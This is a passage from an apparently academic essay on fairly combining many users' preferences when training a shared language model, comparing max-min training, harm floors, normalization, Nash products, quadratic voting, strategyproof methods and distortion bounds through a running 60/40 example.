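But price luck affects both sides. If the model gives B, the 60 lose because they share the model with 40 people who want long answers, which they didn't choose to do. So the 40's bad price luck isn't enough to show that the model should give B. Luck egalitarians also have to know which users would be worse off under each answer, and by how much, and they can't learn that from the gaps.

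### Training for the worst-off

Developers who wanted to protect people from bad luck could train the model to help whoever was worst off, instead of the average user. This is called max-min training, because it maximizes the minimum. One such method is MaxMin-RLHF, which Wojtowicz and colleagues mention among several that use latent types. These types are groups of people with similar preferences, which developers infer from people's choices. In MaxMin-RLHF, developers estimate a separate reward model for each type and then train the language model to raise the lowest average score among the types.

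Max-min training gives each type equal standing, regardless of how many people belong to it. It would treat the 60 and the 40 equally, and would do the same for 99 users and one. This protects small minorities, but it can also leave everyone else much worse off. Arneson concedes a similar problem for equal opportunity for welfare. Some people's bad luck is so severe that trying to make up for it would use nearly all of a society's resources and still leave them badly off. He concludes that equality is one value among several and must sometimes give way.

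Max-min training also requires a way to tell which type is worst off, and the scores don't show this because they have no fixed zero. If the reward model for the 40 added 10 points to every answer, the 60 would always have the lowest score, so the trained model would always give A. Developers therefore have to choose a baseline from which to measure how well each person is doing.

One possibility is to measure each user's gain over her worst answer. If the model gives A with probability p, each of the 60 gains 2p on average and each of the 40 gains 6(1 − p). The smaller of these is as large as possible when they are equal:

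2p = 6(1 − p), so p = 0.75

Another is to measure each user's loss relative to the answer that is best for her. Each of the 60 then loses 2(1 − p) and each of the 40 loses 6p. The two losses are equal when p = 0.25. Developers could also measure relative to a coin toss between the two answers, but then they would have to toss the coin, because any other mixture would leave someone worse off than the coin toss does.

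| Baseline | How often the model gives A | Each user's position | Average gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst answer | 75% | 1.5 above her worst | −0.3 |
| Coin toss | 50% | same as a coin toss | 0 |
| Best answer | 25% | 1.5 below her best | 0.3 |

The gaps and the rule are the same in every row, yet the model's behaviour ranges from mostly A to mostly B. Choosing a baseline means assuming when people are equally well off. Measuring from the best answer makes sense if a fully described answer leaves a blind user as well off as sighted users are with their favourite, while measuring from the worst makes sense if all users are equally badly off when they get the answer they don't want.

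Measuring from the worst answer gives people less of what they want the more strongly they want it. If the utility monster has a gap of 199 and 99 other users each have a gap of 2, the model would give the monster's answer only 1 percent of the time, because even that small share benefits him a lot. If his gap were just 0.1, the model would give his answer 95 percent of the time, although he hardly cares. Measuring from the best answer reverses this, so the model would give his answer 99 percent of the time with a gap of 199 and 5 percent with a gap of 0.1.

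Developers wouldn't need a baseline if they knew how well off everyone was. Suppose each of the 60 gets 4 units of welfare from a short answer and 2 from a long one. The 40 are connoisseurs who have learned to enjoy long answers more, and each gets 10 from a long answer and 4 from a short one. Max-min training would always give the short answer, which leaves everyone at 4. If the connoisseurs had only made themselves harder to please, and got 4 from a long answer and −2 from a short one, the model would give the long answer 75 percent of the time. Max-min training would therefore give long answers only in the second case, where the connoisseurs had made themselves worse off on purpose. Arneson and the earlier Cohen would refuse to help them.

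### Floors under each user's welfare

Developers could maximize total welfare while guaranteeing each user a minimum, called a harm floor, instead of maximizing the welfare of the worst-off. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model trained this way acts as though some users had extra weight. A user who would stay above her floor without the guarantee keeps her ordinary weight, w. A user who would otherwise fall below her floor gets a weight of w + η, where η is just large enough to keep her at the floor.

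Suppose again that no one may be more than 0.5 worse off than with a coin toss, which limits B to 75 percent of the time. If everyone starts with a weight of 1, this limit binds for the 60, and their weight rises to 2. The two answers then tie, because 60 × 2 × 2 equals 40 × 6, so the model can mix them.

The extra weight here goes to the 60, who have the milder preference. If the 40 are blind, the floor takes long answers away from them to protect people who only mildly dislike those answers. A luck egalitarian would want to know whether the 60 were really worse off than the blind users before agreeing to that, but the floor depends only on how each person does compared with random answers.

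If the developers had started by giving each of the 40 a third of the weight of each of the 60, to cancel out the difference in their gaps, A would have won and the harm floors would have taken effect for the 40 instead. So harm floors add weight for whoever would lose too much under the developers' original weights.

Developers can set the floors in several ways. A floor of zero means nobody does worse than with random answers, so developers can always meet it by giving random answers. They could also let each person lose up to some fraction of the most she could gain. With a fraction of one half, each of the 60 could lose 0.5 and each of the 40 could lose 1.5, so people who cared more would have to accept larger losses. If developers set everyone's floor at the highest level they can guarantee to all, they get max-min training, with total welfare as a tie-breaker.

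Wojtowicz and colleagues tried three floors on their data from 2,387 people. By construction, nobody fell below the floor, but the average person did less well as the floor approached zero. This loss came from including a small number of people whose floors were binding. Their preferences are expensive in the relevant sense, because protecting them takes an unusual amount from everyone else.

These results are calculated from estimated preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues described the chatbot answers by 15 features, so the floor might not protect someone who cared about anything those features missed. The floor also applies to a person's average over all the questions in use. A blind user's average could be well above the floor because the model answered most of her questions well, even if she couldn't use its answers about medicines.

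Max-min training and harm floors both ignore whether people chose their preferences. Both methods would treat the 40 connoisseurs the same as 40 blind users if the two groups had the same gaps. The formula for harm floors allows a different floor for each person, so a developer could in principle protect only users whose losses were bad luck. The developer would need to tell from feedback, or from what users say about themselves, who had chosen their preferences. Even then, connoisseurs who shared the model would get the same long answers as the blind users.

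## The case for giving every user equal influence

Developers who give every user equal influence don't need to know who chose their preferences, who is worst off or how much anyone stands to gain. In the 60/40 example, the short answer, A, wins whether the 40 are connoisseurs or blind, and it would still win if each of them had a gap of 60.

People accept equal influence in elections, where a passionate voter and a lukewarm one each get one vote. Equal influence also stops a utility monster, someone whose preferences are far stronger than anyone else's, from dominating everyone else, and it can remove the temptation to exaggerate how strongly one feels. But these reasons don't all support the same rule. Developers could give users an equal vote on every question, or equal total influence that they can use more of where they care most.

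### Putting everyone on the same scale

One way to equalize influence is normalization, which means rescaling each user's scores before adding them up. If u(x) is a user's utility from answer x, three common methods replace it with v(x):

- Range normalization: v(x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)
- Variance normalization: v(x) = (u(x) − average u) / standard deviation of u
- Fixed-total normalization: v(x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / total of (u − lowest u) over all the answers

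Range normalization gives each user's favourite answer a score of 1 and their least favourite a 0. Variance normalization gives every user's scores the same spread around their average. Fixed-total normalization gives each user one point to divide among the answers.

When there are only two answers, all three methods give everyone the same gap between them, so each person has one vote. With more answers, they can differ a lot. Suppose the model can give ten answers, and each user finds some of them good and the rest equally bad. After rescaling, the gap between a good answer and a bad one is as follows:

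| Answers the user finds good | Range | Variance | Fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 5 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.11 |

Fixed-total normalization, which gives each user 1 point to divide among the answers, penalizes people who are easy to please. Suppose there are ten answers, one of which is a bare diagram. Eight blind users can use any answer except the diagram, so each splits the point evenly among the other nine. One other user likes only the diagram and gives it the full point. The diagram wins with 1 point, because each of the other answers gets only 0.89 points from the eight users together.

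Adding up range-normalized utilities is called relative utilitarianism. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, but Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, do so by adding a condition about conflicts between two people. Like Harsanyi, they measure strength of preference by the gambles a person would accept. Suppose Ann's utility is 0.7 for one answer and 0.4 for another, so she prefers the first with a strength of 0.3. Bob prefers the second with the same strength, and everyone else is indifferent. Under Karni and Weymark's condition, the two answers are equally good overall. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this condition implies that everyone's range-normalized utility has the same weight.

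The proof also assumes that for each person there is some pair of gambles about which only she has a preference. The 60 don't meet this assumption, because they share a model and all want the same thing. But the main dispute is over the condition itself, which treats Ann's 0.3 and Bob's 0.3 as equal gains. Karni and Weymark say openly that this is a moral judgment. They treat everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if some people have more. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". On this view, the 40 may gain more from B than the 60 gain from A, but developers should not act on the difference.

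In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) arrive at the same rule from voting theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that, with three or more options, no rule can combine people's rankings into a collective one and meet a short list of attractive conditions. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by allowing the collective ranking to reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. They proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the weaker conditions.

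Range normalization scales a user's scores by the gap between her best and worst answers, so one extreme answer can shrink all her other preferences. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have instead defended variance normalization as a way of giving everyone an equal say. Suppose a user adds her scores to a much larger total from other people, and that this total is equally likely to favour any answer. Her expected benefit from taking part, measured in her own rescaled scores, is then proportional to the variance of those scores, so equal variances give everyone the same expected benefit.

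### An answer that nobody wants

A drawback of all three methods is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose user X scores answer A at 0 and answer B at 1, while user Y scores A at 1 and B at 0, so the answers tie. Now add answer C, which X scores at −9 and Y at 0.

| | X's score | Y's score | X after range normalization | Y after range normalization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
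| A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A now wins by 1.9 to 1.0, although neither X nor Y has changed their mind about A or B. X's scores now cover a range of 10, so her preference for B over A counts for only 0.1. A also wins under the other two methods, by about 2.0 to 0.1 with variance normalization and 1.5 to 0.5 with a fixed total.

If X is blind and C is a diagram she cannot use, just having C as an option cuts her influence on the choice between A and B to a tenth. She could restore the tie by pretending not to mind C. A developer who wanted A to win could also add C to the comparison without intending to use it.

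Dhillon and Mertens open with a quotation that presents this dependence as unavoidable. If we have to infer the strength of someone's preferences from her choices, we can't tell how strongly she prefers B to A without knowing how she compares both with something else. X's score for C shows that the difference between A and B is small by her own standards. But it doesn't show that the difference is smaller for her than for Y, and the new result depends on that.

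Developers could limit manipulation by fixing the list of answers in advance. But if the list included everything the model could write, each user's scale would depend on how much she dreaded the worst answers, and someone who dreaded them more than most would have less say over ordinary ones.

### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

Developers can also remove differences of scale by multiplying people's gains together. The result is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in his theory of bargaining. Suppose the model gives A with probability p, and measure each user's gain from her worst answer. Each of the 60 gains 2p and each of the 40 gains 6(1 − p), so the product is

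(2p)⁶⁰ × (6(1 − p))⁴⁰

The 2 and the 6 multiply the expression by a constant, so they don't affect which p makes it largest. The best p is 0.6, so the model gives A 60 percent of the time. It would do the same if the 40 users had a gap of 600. With one utility monster and 99 other users, the monster would get its preferred answer 1 percent of the time.

So the Nash product gives the minority a share of the answers, whereas adding up normalized scores gives the majority its answer every time. The Nash product can also favour compromises. In the earlier example about summaries, one group values a long summary at 4, another values a short one at 4, and both value a medium one at 1. The third group values only the medium one, at 1. Range normalization makes the third group's gap of 1 between best and worst count as much as the others' gaps of 4, so the medium summary always wins. Maximizing the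 Nash product selects the medium summary two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time.

The unwanted answer also affects the Nash product. For X and Y, maximising the product means giving A and B equally often, but once C is available it means always giving A, because both of X's gains over her worst answer are now large. Like max-min training, the Nash product depends on the baseline developers use to measure gains.

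### A budget of influence

Giving every user an equal vote on each question can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three users share a model that answers three types of question. Each user cares most about a different type, for which she prefers answer B to answer A by 6 points while the other two prefer A by 2. Majority voting gives A for all three types, so each user gets her preferred answer on two types, for a total of 4 points, and misses out on 6 points on the third. All three would be better off if the model always gave B. According to Stanford's course text, voting on issues one at a time is generally not Pareto efficient, which means it can choose an outcome when everyone would prefer another.

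Developers could avoid this by giving each user 100 points to divide among the questions. If the three users divide their points in proportion to their gaps, each puts 60 on the type she cares about most and 20 on each of the others. B then beats A by 60 points to 40 on every type. The comparison uses only the relative strength of each person's own preferences, so nobody has to decide whether one user's 6 is worth as much as another's.

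Giving each user the same number of points to spend on their preferences is the equal-influence rule closest to Dworkin's auction, in which people bid from equal budgets. A user who trains herself to care more about long answers must use her own points to act on that taste, which leaves her fewer for everything else. The developers don't need to know how she acquired the taste.

Dividing points in proportion to gaps is equivalent to range normalization over all the questions at once, because the difference between the best and worst possible models for a user is the sum of her gaps. The result for any one question therefore depends on how much people care about the other questions. Suppose the only other issue is the model's tone, where the 60 have a gap of 8 and the 40 have a gap of 4. Each of the 60 puts 20 points on length and each of the 40 puts 60, so B wins by 2,400 to 1,200. If the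 40 had a gap of 54 over tone, they would each put only 10 points on length, and A would win by 1,200 to 400.

But people may not divide their points so evenly. Someone who wanted the most from her budget would usually put it all on one question. Quadratic voting discourages this because the number of points it requires is the square of the number of votes. One vote on a question takes 1 point, two take 4 and ten take 100. The tenth vote alone takes 19 points, while a first vote on another question takes 1. If a vote is equally likely to matter on every question, a user does best by casting votes in proportion to her gaps. In the first case above, each of the 60 would cast about 2.4 votes on length and each of the 40 about 8.3, so B would win by 333 to 146. Voting this way has the same effect as variance normalization over all possible models, if each question is equally likely to go either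 way.

Quadratic voting still gives users some reasons to misreport their preferences. A user who is sure which option will win the vote on response length can save her votes for tone, even if she also cares about length. Quadratic voting also requires a lot of effort from people who may just want help with an email, so it would probably suit a few decisions about a model's default behaviour better than millions of separate answers.

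Equal budgets are also hard on people whose needs affect everything they do. A blind user who needs descriptions for ten types of question can put only 10 of her 100 points on each. It would take ten users like her to match one person who puts all 100 points on a single type. Dworkin would not regard her means as equal to other users'. His followers could give her a larger budget, or meet her need in some other way before handing out the points.

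### Who gains by exaggerating

If developers counted stated intensity in full, the 40 would win by 240 to 120. The 60 could reverse that by claiming a gap of 5, for 300, and the 40 could respond by claiming a gap of 8, for 320. Neither side would have a reason to stop, and honest people would lose influence to anyone willing to exaggerate.

Standard reward training has a milder form of this problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a user always gains by acting as if her preferences were stronger than they are, which she does by picking her favourite more consistently. If each of the 60 chose A every time, instead of 88 percent of the time, A's share of the comparisons would rise from 53 to 60 percent, the most they could achieve. Once everyone always picks their favourite, training amounts to counting votes, and the incentive to exaggerate disappears.

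Methods that try to estimate the size of people's gaps give them more reason to exaggerate. A user with a gap of 2 can make it look like 6 by changing only about 12 choices in 100. If all 60 did this, a developer who added up the estimated gaps would find A ahead by 360 to 240.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. In the earlier calculation for max-min training, the 40 got B 25 percent of the time when developers measured gains from each user's worst answer. If they understated how much they cared, claiming a gap of 1 instead of 6, they would get B 67 percent of the time.

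The other method maximizes estimated total welfare, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest labeler can ruin it. In their example, one labeler disagrees strongly with everyone else and overstates a preference about a feature that makes no difference to anyone. This is like a user who wants B claiming to care strongly about a trivial detail that only B has. With hundreds of millions of users, one person probably has too little influence to bother lying. The danger is greater when groups coordinate or the pool of labelers is small, as it was for InstructGPT.

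Making a method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 1 percent for 100 labelers. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory to show that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. That person may want something everyone else hates, and the two options may be nearly worthless to everybody.

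They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer. Medians are hard to manipulate. If five users want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 paragraphs, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last user claims to want 500. The average would jump from 3 to 102. Since the estimates are uncertain, the method picks the model with the best worst-case result across all medians consistent with the data. If each labeler supplies four times as many comparisons, the limit on what a labeler can gain by lying falls by half.

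This guarantee assumes that developers can adjust every feature independently, for instance by making a model both very detailed and very short. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the method approaches the best average utility as the numbers of labelers and comparisons increase, because the median then comes close to the average. That seems to require preferences that are spread fairly evenly around the average. Among the 60 and the 40, the median user prefers A by 2 while the average preference is for B by 1.2, and adding more users in the same proportions would change neither figure.

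### Voting on direction alone

When there are only two answers, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this to a model that faces many questions, each with two possible answers. Users vote for one answer to each question, and their votes don't show how strongly they prefer it. Any voting rule is strategyproof in this setting if an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous choice always wins. A user's welfare is the sum of her welfare on each question, and she controls only her own vote on each. Voting for the answer she prefers can only help her, so she can't do better than to vote honestly on every question.

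This is a strong argument for ignoring stated intensity, but it doesn't show that everyone's vote should count equally. The result also covers rules with unequal weights, as long as the developers fix the weights before anyone reports a preference. For example, they could give each screen-reader user two votes, and nobody would gain by misstating a preference between A and B. But some people might pretend to use a screen reader, so the developers would have to verify who uses one.

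The result also assumes that what a user wants on one question doesn't depend on how the model answers another. Someone who likes long answers only with headings might regret an honest vote for length if the vote on headings went against her.

### How much welfare is lost

The main objection to ignoring the intensity of preferences is that a few people may suffer great losses so that many others can have something they barely want. In a random dictatorship, the model answers each question as a randomly chosen user would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method has unbounded *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. However developers set each user's chance of being chosen, some populations would get an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The theorem holds except when only one person's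 welfare counts.

Suppose 99 users prefer A with a gap of 1 and one user prefers B with a gap of 1,000. Always giving B would put the average user 4.5 ahead of a coin toss. A random dictatorship that picks each user with equal probability gives A 99 percent of the time, which puts the average user 4.4 behind a coin toss. The theorem is about random dictatorships, but majority voting does slightly worse in this case because it always gives A. Any rule that uses only the direction of people's preferences would treat this population the same as one in which the 99 had a gap of 1,000 and the lone user a gap of 1.

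Real disagreements may be less lopsided. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of human choices to calculate how much less welfare a random dictatorship with equal chances would produce than maximizing total utility. One set contains the chatbot choices described earlier. The smallest set came from 19 people connected with a food charity, who each made 45 choices.

| What people chose between | Average split between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
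|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Groups to save in a trolley problem | about 70 to 30 | 41.8% |

The extreme pattern behind the theorem did not appear in any of the four cases. In the kidney and donated food cases, people mostly agreed about which considerations favoured an option but differed over how much they mattered. Chatbot answers and trolley problems divided people more deeply. When choices were close to deterministic, welfare varied less from person to person under the random dictatorship than under the other methods, which matters to anyone who wants people to fare equally well.

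These percentages probably overstate how much welfare is lost by ignoring intensity, because some of the loss comes from using a lottery. If everyone had the same gap and every question split people 80 to 20, intensity wouldn't vary. A random dictatorship would still lose 40 percent of the achievable welfare, because it gives the minority's answer a fifth of the time, while majority voting would lose none. The percentages also depend on adding up estimated gaps as though a logit were worth the same to everyone, which a supporter of equal influence need not accept.

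### Answers in proportion to their supporters

Some people would see the minority's fifth of the answers as fair rather than wasteful. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a case where slightly more than half of users prefer one of two answers. They compare standard training with Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that looks for a model no other model would beat in head-to-head comparisons. If developers don't limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, both methods produce a model that always gives the majority's answer. A tiny shift in opinion could then make the model always give the other one.

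Kim and colleagues propose *population-proportional alignment*. They group users by their favourite answer and require the model to give each group's favourite at a rate of at least some fraction of the group's share of users. If that fraction is set to 1, the model gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent in the 60/40 example, as it does under the Nash product.

They also limit what a group can gain by misreporting. A group with population share w can never raise its favourite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. If γ₁ is 0.8, a group of 40 percent can reach at most 52 percent. If γ₁ is 1, its limit is 40 percent, the same as its population share. Individuals may still have a reason to lie, but no group can raise its favourite's probability to 100 percent unless it makes up the whole population.

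A random dictatorship with equal chances meets both requirements perfectly. But developers can't implement it from pooled comparisons alone, because these don't show how many people have each favourite. Suppose half of the users rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If users were spread equally over all six possible rankings, every comparison would still split evenly, but B would be a third of users' favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are consistent with the data and train a model that stays close to them. Developers can adjust a setting to trade proportionality against choosing an answer that beats every other by a majority, if there is one.

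The theory assumes that people always pick the answer they rank higher. If the 60 sometimes pick B because they don't care very much, the group sizes inferred from the comparisons are 53 and 47 percent, which partly reflect how strongly people feel. The proportional requirement also depends only on people's favourites, so it gives no credit to an answer that everyone ranks second.

Giving answers in proportion to how many users prefer them may still be of little use to people who need one kind of answer reliably. A blind user who gets a usable reply only 40 percent of the time, at random, can't depend on the model. The 60 percent of users who prefer the other kind of reply are also disappointed 40 percent of the time.

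## Whether strength of preference can be measured and compared

A blind user who gets an answer she cannot use seems to lose more than a sighted user who gets a long-winded one. That is an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person gains or loses more than another. The 60/40 example assumes such judgments by treating a gap of 6 as three times as large a loss as a gap of 2. In practice, developers have to get these judgments from feedback or do without.

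Which comparisons they need depends on the rule they use. Suppose we change one user's scores and leave everyone else's alone.

| Rule | Add 10 to all her scores | Multiply all her scores by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's scores | No effect | Ten times the influence |
| Help whoever is worst off | Can change the result | Can change the result |
| Normalize the scores, then add them up | No effect | No effect |

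To count intensity in full, developers must know how much one user gains compared with another, but not who is better off to begin with. To choose between always giving A and always giving B under max-min training, they must know who would be worst off under each, but not by how much. Developers could have one kind of knowledge without the other. For example, it may be obvious that a description helps a blind user more than it annoys a sighted one, but unclear which of them has the better life.

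Normalization replaces both comparisons with a convention, for example that the difference in value between the best and worst answers is the same for everyone. Karni and Weymark defend the convention as fair, but nobody has shown that it is true.

### Carefulness looks like intensity

The Bradley-Terry model infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. But some people also choose more carefully than others. To keep the two apart, we can write the chance that a user picks her favourite as σ(β × d). Here d is the difference in utility between the answers, and β, the inverse temperature, measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. (This β has nothing to do with the drift penalty in training, which has the same symbol.)

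Suppose Ann and Bob both prefer B to A by 1 unit of utility. Ann reads both answers closely and has a β of 3, while Bob skims them and has a β of 1. Ann picks B 95 percent of the time and Bob picks it 73 percent of the time, so their fitted gaps are 3 and 1. A developer who adds up the gaps gives Ann three times as much influence as Bob, although their preferences are equally strong. Collecting more choices would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ratio. Cara, who skims like Bob but cares three times as much, would pick B as often as Ann does.

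This could reverse the result of the 60/40 example even if the recorded choices stay the same. If the 40 have a β of 3 and the 60 have a β of 1, everyone's preference is worth 2 units of utility, and A leads by an average of 0.4 units per person. If instead the 60 are the careful group, with a β of 3, and the 40 have a β of 1, the preferences of the 60 are worth only 0.67 units each and those of the 40 are worth 6, so B leads by an average of 2 units per person.

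How carefully people choose probably varies a lot. People get tired, use small screens or know little about the subject. Someone who has to listen to two long answers one after the other may have trouble comparing them, and her choices would understate how much she cares.

If everyone had the same known β, developers could recover the average utilities by asking each user to compare the same pair several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repetitions this takes. The obvious method is to estimate each user's utility gap between the two options, cap it at the largest possible value and average the results. The cap lowers the estimates of large gaps, so detecting a difference in average utility half as large takes four times as many repetitions.

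Aiyer and Shao's better methods need only a fixed number of extra repetitions for each halving. One of them scores each user by

H(wins) − H(losses), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

and divides by β. A user who picks B in all five comparisons scores 2.28 in logits, and one who picks it in four scores 1.08. Averaged over many users, the error shrinks exponentially as the number of repetitions grows.

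The number of repetitions needed also depends on β, and large gaps are hard to measure. If every user in the 60/40 example compared A and B five times, this method would on average put A ahead by 0.07. With 10 comparisons it would put B ahead by 0.04, and with 100 by 0.78, while B's true lead is 1.2. A user with a gap of 6 has to make hundreds of choices before her record looks much different from that of someone with a gap of 60. Real records are far shorter. Aiyer and Shao report that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, had fewer than three votes per user.

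### The just noticeable difference

In an older proposal for comparing people, the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count equally, whoever the person is. Under this proposal, Ann's extra influence would not be a mistake. Psychologists call the smallest change that someone reliably detects a just noticeable difference, where "reliably" usually means 75 percent of the time.

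Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend a version of the proposal based on choices. They use an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who pointed out that nobody can taste the difference one more grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee. Yet most people care how much sugar is in their coffee, so there must be a threshold below which they don't react to a difference. The number of thresholds between two cups then measures how strongly someone prefers one to the other.

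In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75 percent chance of choosing an answer corresponds to a gap of 1.1 logits, which is one just noticeable difference. Adding up gaps in logits is therefore the same as counting just noticeable differences. Ann's gap of 6 logits between A and B contains about 5.5 of them, and Bob's gap of 2 contains about 1.8, so under Edgeworth's proposal Ann should have three times as much influence as Bob.

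Argenziano and Gilboa derive this rule from one main condition. If only one person's situation changes, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does, and treat it as too small to matter when she can't tell the difference. One noticeable step for Ann then counts as much as one for Bob, and counting steps gives a sum in which each person's utility is divided by her threshold. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the argument relies on changes that affect one person at a time, but changes to a shared model can't be limited to one person.

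The rule fits some common judgments. A disabled driver may notice every hundred metres between the car park and the door, while another driver hardly notices the walk. A starving person notices the bread that ten cents can buy, but someone who spends $500 a day wouldn't notice an extra dollar. Argenziano and Gilboa stress that these comparisons don't require any assumptions about levels, such as that "misery" or "bliss" means the same thing for everyone.

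Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss a case in which the rule looks unfair. An expert and a novice must share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The expert gets the better bottle because he notices many more differences between them, but he may have this expertise because he was rich enough to learn about wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the novice could learn too. Over a longer period, the rule may give her some of the good wine now so that she can appreciate more of it later. That might help the novice, but it gives the connoisseurs in the 60/40 example extra influence because they practised, which is what Dworkin objected to.

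Another objection concerns changes that nobody notices. Suppose everyone in a country gives one cent to the same man. He becomes rich and nobody else notices a loss. Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, had derived the same kind of sum from a majority principle. If at least half of the people noticeably prefer one option and nobody noticeably prefers the other, society should prefer it. Argenziano and Gilboa object that with two people, this principle would justify taking a cent from one whenever the other would notice the gain. Their own condition doesn't apply to such transfers, because they change more than one person's situation. This could realistically happen with chatbots, since a developer could add a few words to the standard answer in every update until the 60 were reading twice as much as before.

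The deeper problem with counting noticeable differences is that people can notice a difference without caring much about it. A proofreader may spot a misplaced comma every time and always choose the corrected answer, but hardly care. A patient may be less reliable at spotting which of two answers gives the right dose, although her health depends on it. Counting noticeable differences gives the proofreader the stronger preference. One can define intensity this way, but it then no longer supports the utilitarian argument, which was about how much people gain or lose.

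### How much welfare choices can guarantee

Suppose, despite these doubts, that everyone has the same β. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can then guarantee. They measure this using distortion. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half the average utility they could have had.

They also assume that every user's utility for every answer lies between 0 and 1. This limits the difference in a user's utility between any two answers to at most 1, or β in logits, so the assumption rules out utility monsters.

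If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers, even with an unlimited number of users. The limit for standard training, which has a separate proof, is the square of this figure, as long as the developers don't restrict how far the model drifts from its starting point.

| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Distortion that standard training never exceeds |
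|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof of the lower limit uses a population whose choices don't show which answer is best. Suppose β is 5 and there are many answers, one of them special. A minority of 19.9 percent values the special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When people choose between the special answer and another, the minority nearly always picks the special one, while the majority picks the other only 62 percent of the time, so the choices split evenly. They also split evenly between any two of the other answers, so a developer can only guess which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.199, compared with 0.080 for any other, a ratio of about 2.5.

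When each user supplies more than one comparison, a method could in principle do better by looking for patterns in individual users' choices. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any method that rarely picks an answer which loses every head-to-head contest. Such methods include standard training and its head-to-head alternative, Nash learning.

When β is large, standard training's distortion reaches at least about β, roughly twice the unavoidable amount. If training restricts how far the model can drift from its starting point, distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers. To illustrate with a similar case, suppose β is 5 and 97 percent of users value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The other 3 percent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. B beats C 3.6 percent of the time and A beats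 C 3.2 percent of the time, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting model almost never gives C and the restriction keeps it that way, the trained model will favour B, whose average utility is 0.03, over A, whose average utility is 0.19.

In this case training favours a tiny group with an intense preference. The 97 percent prefer A to B, but they choose C over either one so reliably that their choices barely reveal that preference. Flattening strong preferences therefore doesn't always help the majority. Gölz and colleagues also prove that if developers select the pairs for comparison in certain uneven ways, the distortion of standard training has no upper limit.

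Nash learning achieves exactly the lowest possible distortion, with or without a restriction on drift and however developers choose the pairs. Gölz and colleagues suggest about 4.6 as a plausible value for β, which means that someone picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1 percent of the time. At that value, Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

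It still allows large losses. In the 60/40 example, suppose β is 6, the majority values A at 1/3 and B at 0, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. Without a restriction on drift, Nash learning always gives A, for an average utility of 0.2, while B would give 0.4. The distortion is therefore 2, within the guarantee of 3. Because distortion is a ratio, it also depends on the utility levels and not just the gaps between them. If the majority valued A at 1 and B at 2/3, their gap would be the same, but the distortion would fall to 1.33.

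These guarantees depend on the assumptions. Nozick's monster in the earlier example had a gap of 199. To include him, developers would have to set β to at least 199, and the best guarantee would then be a distortion of about 100.

### Asking people how much they care

Developers could ask people directly how strong their preferences are instead of inferring it from their choices. PRISM, a public dataset of individuals' feedback on chatbots, includes ratings of answers on a scale, but two people who both give a 90 may not be equally satisfied.

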